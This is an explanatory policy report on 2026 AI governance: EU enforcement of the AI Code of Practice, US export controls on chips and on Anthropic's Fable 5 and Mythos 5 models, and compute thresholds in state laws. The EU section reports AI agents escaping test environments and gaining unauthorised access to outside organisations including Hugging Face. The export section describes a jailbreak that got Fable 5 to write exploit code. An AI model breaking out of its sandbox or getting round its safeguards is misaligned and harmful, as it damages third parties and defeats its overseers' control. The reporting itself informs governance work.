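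Even for companies, the dates of their safety frameworks are a reason to be cautious about crediting the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the code with the frameworks leading companies had in force. OpenAI's dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, after the March draft of the code but before the final version. xAI's dated from August and Google DeepMind's from September, after the final version. Meta issued a new version of its framework four days after the code was published, but still refused to sign the code. All these companies had published some kind of framework before July 2025, so the existence of one is little evidence of the code's influence.

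*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matched the code's safety measures to things companies already did. Much of the code, like much of SB 53, gave legal weight to existing promises. The code's own contribution was to make those promises more specific and let an official check them.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is better evidence of the code's influence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it as a model document for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU code and secondarily on California's SB 53 and existing company policies. METR evidently found the EU's text the most useful starting point, probably because it was the most detailed. A developer that used the template to comply with SB 53 would be following European rules that no Californian official had asked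 for. But the template's existence doesn't show that companies adopted it.

The code's influence on US law looks weak. SB 53 shares the code's basic structure of frameworks, reports and incident notices, and Californian drafters could have read drafts of the code from November 2024 onward. However, the earlier SB 1047 already contained similar duties. SB 53 also differs from the EU rules in its compute threshold and its definition of dangerous risk, and it has a revenue test that the AI Act lacks. The clearest reference to Europe was in an Illinois bill that would have let developers meet its publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules, but Illinois passed a different bill.

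### The first use of the Commission's powers

Before most of the AI Act applied, companies had asked the EU to pause it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask companies for information but couldn't compel them to provide it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to let the EU examine its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to take specific measures, and impose fines. It can fine a company for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation, even if the company has broken no other rule. A regulation setting out the procedure for evaluations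 and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators, and how they monitored use, as Euractiv reported. It also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and said some providers hadn't received the security request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

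In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen said the first requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

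The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

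The Commission has limited capacity for these cases. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The code's drafters had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. The Commission also faces political pressure from President Trump, who threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If the Commission drops a case or settles for little, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the law, the staffing or the tariff threat was the reason.

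### Does the AI Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both attacks happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law clearly doesn't cover such activity and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say the company had put an escaped agent into service.

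Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official read the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack on it affected customers in the EU.

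Both sides can find support in the texts. The Act's exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase to mean a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape. The code helps the Commission more, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage systemic risks during development, before a model reaches the market. The two companies could reply that a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to explain.

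The Commission could avoid part of this argument by focusing on models that the companies later sold in Europe. It could then ask whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of those models, using the escapes as evidence that they hadn't. Stanciuc's article mentions a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

A ruling for the Commission would give developers in California a reason under EU law to secure their internal tests, since an escaped agent can reach a server in the EU as easily as a nearby one. If the companies won, most of the Act's protection would start at release, even though developers may keep the most capable models in-house for months before then. EU lawmakers would then have to amend the Act to close the gap.

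The case may also end without resolving the objection about testing. The Act allows a company to offer safety commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. That could improve security faster than years of litigation, but the next company could raise the same objection.

Both companies in the first publicly known inquiry signed the full code, and how the Commission treats them will also affect the code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will shape whether companies take the code seriously or see it as a gesture. Fewer developers will have a reason to sign a revised version if these two end up worse off than companies that refused. But if the Commission responds lightly to a serious breach because they signed, other companies will learn that signing protects them whether or not they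 follow the code.

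## What did the first export controls on AI chips and on an AI model establish?

The US Commerce Department used the same legal tool, an "is informed" letter, to restrict AI chips in 2022 and an AI model in 2026. In such a letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence, instead of adding an item to the public list that applies to every exporter.

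The department published a general rule within six weeks of sending the letters about chips. It spent 18 days in private talks with the company that received the letter about a model, then withdrew the requirement. It has published no rule on when it might restrict another model.

### The letters of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell two chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to China and Russia. AMD, a rival chipmaker, received similar instructions. The government said it was worried about military use. The public learned of the letter because Nvidia had to warn investors that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk.

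The department had sent such letters before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes them as a fairly regular tool for controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often a forerunner of broader public restrictions. Broader restrictions followed in this case on 7 October 2022, when BIS issued a rule that applied to every exporter. The rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment and some work by US persons, according to a Federal Register passage quoted in Visual Compliance's *Recent Changes to Master List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons*. The department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses.

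Officials deliberated mostly in private. In 2021, an expert commission created by Congress recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In September 2022, three weeks after the letters, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan explained the new policy in a speech. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies but now wanted as large a lead as possible.

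BIS issued the October rule as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking comments, so nobody outside government could comment on the text before it applied. The chip controls didn't establish this practice, because BIS already used it often.

### What the later chip controls kept

BIS has revised the 2022 controls several times without abandoning their basic design, in which a chip above a certain performance needs a licence.

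| Date | Step | Kept from 2022 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter chip rules | Licences for chips above a performance limit | New performance test, more countries, and coverage of Chinese companies' units abroad |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Licences for the same kinds of chips | Licences needed worldwide, and a first control on model weights |
| April 2025 | Letter on Nvidia's H20 | The "is informed" letter | Used on a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within the limits |
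| January 2026 | Rule on H200-class chips | The licence requirement | Case-by-case review for China in place of a presumption of denial |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for advanced chips | Covers chips in data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies |

Nvidia soon worked around the 2022 limit, which depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, by slowing that connection and selling the result in China as the A800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test. Its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* presented the October 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022. BIS also extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment, which had covered exports to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's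 *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which the Commerce Department restricted by letter in April 2025.

The AI diffusion rule was the most ambitious extension. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the unpublished weights of some models (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The weights control used the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's 2023 reporting order. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls it the first export control on model weights. Biden officials reportedly consulted President-elect Trump's team about the rule, but the new administration rejected it.

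Accounts differ on when the rule ended. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission. More than a year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the control on weights as one that BIS was not currently enforcing, which suggests that it had not been formally repealed.

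Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operated. The diffusion rule moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS used a press release to end enforcement of the diffusion rule, companies could argue that the older requirement no longer applied either. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used this gap to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

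On 31 May 2026 BIS said the requirement had applied all along. But data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The administration had meant to discard Biden's addition and keep the earlier controls, but by then the two were hard to separate.

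### Selling and renting restricted chips

The licence requirement also gave the government bargaining power. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Under the rules that followed in January 2026, these chips presumably pass through the United States for laboratory testing and incur a 25% tariff on entry (*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Sellers must also certify that there is enough supply for US customers and that they have safeguards against unauthorised remote use (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

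The Biden administration defended the 2022 controls purely on security grounds, which don't suggest that the sales would become acceptable at some price. But a president can charge for permission only if companies need it, so the 2022 controls made these deals possible. The deals illustrate Volokh's point that officials can use an earlier measure for purposes its supporters never intended.

The administration tightened controls again with a rule in force from 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them in other countries, so the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. It also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of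 countries and adds new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than by BIS. The basic design of the chip controls has therefore lasted under two presidents who disagreed about much of the detail, and under officials from outside the agency that created it, although whom to refuse has been much less settled.

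### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in a dispute when the department turned to AI models. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it had never before applied to a US company. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

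Meanwhile, the White House was working on a milder way to review new models. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Companies had objected that the 90 days allowed in an earlier plan would slow them down relative to China. The order ruled out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

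On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, but exempted permanent residents. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

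Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. R Street points out that a customer can sign up with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. An order about foreigners therefore led to a worldwide shutdown. No earlier chip control had done this, and a customer who already had an A100 in 2022 could keep using it.

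Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The order was the first of its kind, although the type of letter was old.

### What had gone wrong with Fable 5?

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it was and what happened before the letter arrived.

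Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls as "a last resort". Another official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

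Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

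These are a company's tests of its own product, but they are specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. None of this refutes Sacks's claim that Anthropic was slow to cooperate, since the company could have been right about the flaw and still handled the government's concerns badly.

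The government may have had other reasons. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), Reuters saw the letter and reported a fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

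In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision (S&P Global, 2026). BIS needs formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments for some licensing decisions, but not for "is informed" letters.

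Officials had put far more thought into the voluntary framework than into the compulsory order. Anthropic says it worked with at least five government bodies over ten weeks while officials developed the framework in the June executive order. Officials sent the letter imposing the compulsory order three days after the models were released.

### How the controls ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had recently filed to go public, so it had a strong reason to settle.

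On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. Fable 5 remained under export control (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the licence requirement for both models in a second letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

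Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

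The other commitments went well beyond this one flaw:

- Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- Anthropic would tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside computing power for government testing and research.
- It would work with other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

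Some of these continued work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company had its own reasons to want a common scale. But computing power for joint research has little to do with fixing a jailbreak. The government seems to have used the licence requirement as leverage to get a broader agreement, much as it used chip licences to get a share of Nvidia's sales.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

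An export normally involves sending something out of the country. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the question and the answer travel. The order's legality depends largely on whether this kind of remote use counts as an export.

US rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Access to the weights probably qualifies, so the department had a reasonable case for restricting foreign employees who worked directly with them. Ordinary customers never see the weights or the source code.

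Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a customer's prompt legally "releases" the model. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability through ordinary use, remote access begins to look like handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something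 like the source, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The possibility of laborious copying therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make remote access a transfer of the technology.

Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis for the restriction. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular kinds of answers. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disputed.

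The letter also matches its stated authority poorly. It cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreigners of every nationality. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which is further evidence against the department because the bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

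The November 2026 chip rule avoids this problem. It requires a licence for the chips in a data centre, which somebody has to ship there, so BIS can restrict remote use without calling that use an export. BIS has no such physical object to control when a model runs on a server in the United States.

No court has settled whether the department's broad reading of the law is correct. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials, which another export law protects. The department lifted its order a week later, which gives a judge an easy reason not to rule. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. The department therefore keeps its position, although many lawyers would expect that reading to have trouble in court.

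### An emergency measure, a standing power or a form of licensing?

The order is easiest to defend as an emergency step. Officials had a report from a credible company that a model released three days earlier had remarkable hacking abilities. If the report was right, each day of argument gave attackers more time. Hoefer notes that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

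This defence is weaker if other models could do the same things. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. A government could restrict a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do, which would make controls rare, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too, which could cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic's evidence matters a great deal under the first test but very little under the second. The department never said which test it was applying. It restricted neither GPT-5.5 nor the other models that Anthropic named, which is hard to explain under either test if Anthropic's results are right.

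On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what it would take to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The agreement that ended the controls left these questions open for the next company to face such controls.

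R Street's main worry is that the order is now a "standing policy tool" that any administration can use against a company it dislikes. Anthropic's history with the government makes this risk more than theoretical. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. His reaction doesn't show that hostility caused the order, and Amazon's report is enough to explain why officials looked at Fable 5 in particular. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether such a decision was motivated by security or hostility.

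Justice Jackson's "loaded weapon" warning applies only in part, because no court has approved the power. But an agency's willingness to use the power may be enough to set a precedent. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was using the June order as a precedent about a month after it was issued. To address this, the Atlantic Council article proposes written findings and automatic expiry.

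Others saw the order as a crude version of a worthwhile policy. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blaming Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

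But Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic complained that the order lacked a fair and transparent process. A company can support a licensing system and object to a particular refusal. The order may still help the case for a law, since companies that face an unpredictable veto have more reason to want clear rules for it. The federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models and the attack on Hugging Face both came later in the year, and the attack explains the bills at least as well as the order does.

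"Standing power without standards" fits the evidence better than the other descriptions. It is accurate whether or not the emergency was real, and Kessler's testimony directly supports it. Whether the order also led to licensing depends on what happened to the models released after Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At first only a small group of partners could use them, and OpenAI had given the government the partners' names. The company said the government had asked it to start this way. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

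The Center for American Progress treats this as a result of the order against Anthropic, and says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened. OpenAI probably did, but the government might have made the same request anyway. It had been worried about AI hacking since April, and the executive order already envisaged early access for trusted partners. The threat of a similar letter more plausibly affected OpenAI's answer than the government's request. OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best product for two weeks, so it had good reason to accept a delay it openly disliked.

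The order had less influence on the framework. Trump had set the 1 August deadline ten days before Lutnick's letter, so agencies would have produced something anyway. They reportedly finished on time, but the White House didn't publish the result. Some secrecy was already planned, because under the executive order the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence that officials learned from the private talks with Anthropic.

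Before Lutnick's letter in June, a developer that ignored the voluntary framework faced no obvious penalty. Now it has to consider that it might receive a similar letter, and Kessler has publicly linked the letter to the framework. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. That goes a little too far, because a licensing system normally has an application, a standard and a formal decision, and nobody outside government knows whether the framework includes them. But developers now have strong reasons to ask the government before they release a model, as they would under a licensing system.

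After October 2022, a chip exporter could look up the performance limit and design a product to fit within it, as Nvidia repeatedly did. AI model makers have no equivalent limit, which makes evasion harder but also means that a careful company can't be sure it has complied.

Foreign governments drew a different lesson, with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney saying the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. The order also denied the EU the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it only days before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that the government would cut off close allies while loosening controls on chip sales to China. The order may have strengthened European plans to depend less on American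 technology, but those plans began before it.

On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists some of what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. If Protect Democracy wins, developers will learn what the government expects of them before they release a model. The case won't decide whether Commerce can lawfully cut off a model's foreign users if its developer refuses to meet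 those expectations.

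## How long do first decisions last?

The Commerce Department's control on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. But a decision can influence later ones after its legal force ends. Three states' laws now use the threshold that Biden's order set to define the most powerful models, and it excludes many of the models those laws were meant to cover.

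### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order also covered data centres able to perform 10^20 operations per second, as Caputo describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). At full speed, such a data centre would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

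The order did not explain its threshold of 10^26 operations, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level. In July 2023, a group of researchers led by Markus Anderljung had already offered the number as an example of a simple test for potentially dangerous models. It was also practical, because it would probably exclude every existing model and cover the next generation. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

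The number was supposed to apply only until the Commerce Secretary defined better technical conditions, which the department would then keep up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold for models, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

### How the number outlived the order

California legislators had picked up the number from the order by then. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26, and SB 53 kept it. SB 53 also repeats wording from the order, such as its description of the computation to be counted as "integer or floating-point operations".

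The first version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, this clause would have covered models trained with less computation. Critics found it vague, and Wiener replaced it with the $100 million cost test. SB 53 dropped the cost test too, leaving computation as the only test of whether a model is covered.

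The abandoned AI diffusion rule and the New York and Illinois laws used the same threshold of 10^26. Legislators had little reason to look for another one, since few if any models had passed it when the first texts appeared and companies had little to lose. A threshold can spread without much scrutiny when it affects almost nobody at first.

### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

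*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 would need about 5 × 10^23 operations to match a model that needed 10^26 in late 2023, a 216-fold reduction. The true figure could be quite different, because efficiency gains vary by task and model size, but even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

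When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models could cross the threshold as computing improved, bringing in companies the law wasn't meant for. Caputo came closer in early 2025, when he argued that companies were shifting from ever-larger initial training runs (pretraining) to other methods, so rules based on the size of those runs would no longer identify the most capable models.

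SB 53 partly addresses Caputo's concern by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers). It doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, though more of this can also make the model more capable. Its definition also doesn't mention the computation another model uses to produce training data.

The later training apparently doesn't push Anthropic's models over the threshold. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes this training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26.

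Under SB 53, a company can be covered when many of its models are not. The definitions published in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* produce these results:

| Situation | Is the model a frontier model? | Is the company a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Yes, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
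| A company that has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 releases another trained with 6 × 10^25 | Not the smaller one | Yes, because of the larger one |
| A company builds one of the world's best models with 9 × 10^25 and has never trained a larger one | No | No, whatever its revenue |
| A company slightly modifies another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train | Yes | No, because it used little computation itself |

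Anthropic is probably in the second situation. It is certainly large enough for the heavier duties. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If at least one of its models has passed 10^26, it must publish a safety framework. But SB 53's requirements for the framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks cover only frontier models. If Anthropic lost control of a smaller model and someone died, SB 53 would not require it to report the incident.

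A company in the third situation would escape California's law altogether, which is more worrying. Anthropic has publicly committed to safety testing and can apply it to all its models, but a company that learned Anthropic's training methods could build a comparable model without having made any such commitment. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover that model if the company offered it in Europe.

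### Can California change the number?

The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. It stopped taking public comments for the first review in early June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his article. The Legislature would have to pass any change. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition by regulation, starting on 1 January 2027.

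The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computation threshold is simple and usually lets developers plan ahead, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude had typically been too high.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring many of the missing models back. A few days before Kaplan's disclosure, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected that a proposed cutoff at that level would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also said 10^25 was about 100 times below the level of leading frontier models. That may be true of the very largest models,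 but by Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Sacks's concern about costs is also weaker in California, where SB 53's revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

Another option is to stop relying on the computation used to train a single model. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. Such laws would cover a company that spent billions on research to make each training run cheaper. Kaplan discusses laboratories pacing their work by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. This measure reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, but not what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

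*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised the state to prepare to replace the measure itself, as well as to change its value. SB 53 allows the department to recommend a replacement, but has no provision for what happens if legislators do nothing.

### Why Section 230 lasted

Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, when few Americans used the internet. Under the law, online services may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of what their users post, so someone defamed in a post can usually sue its author but not the website. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

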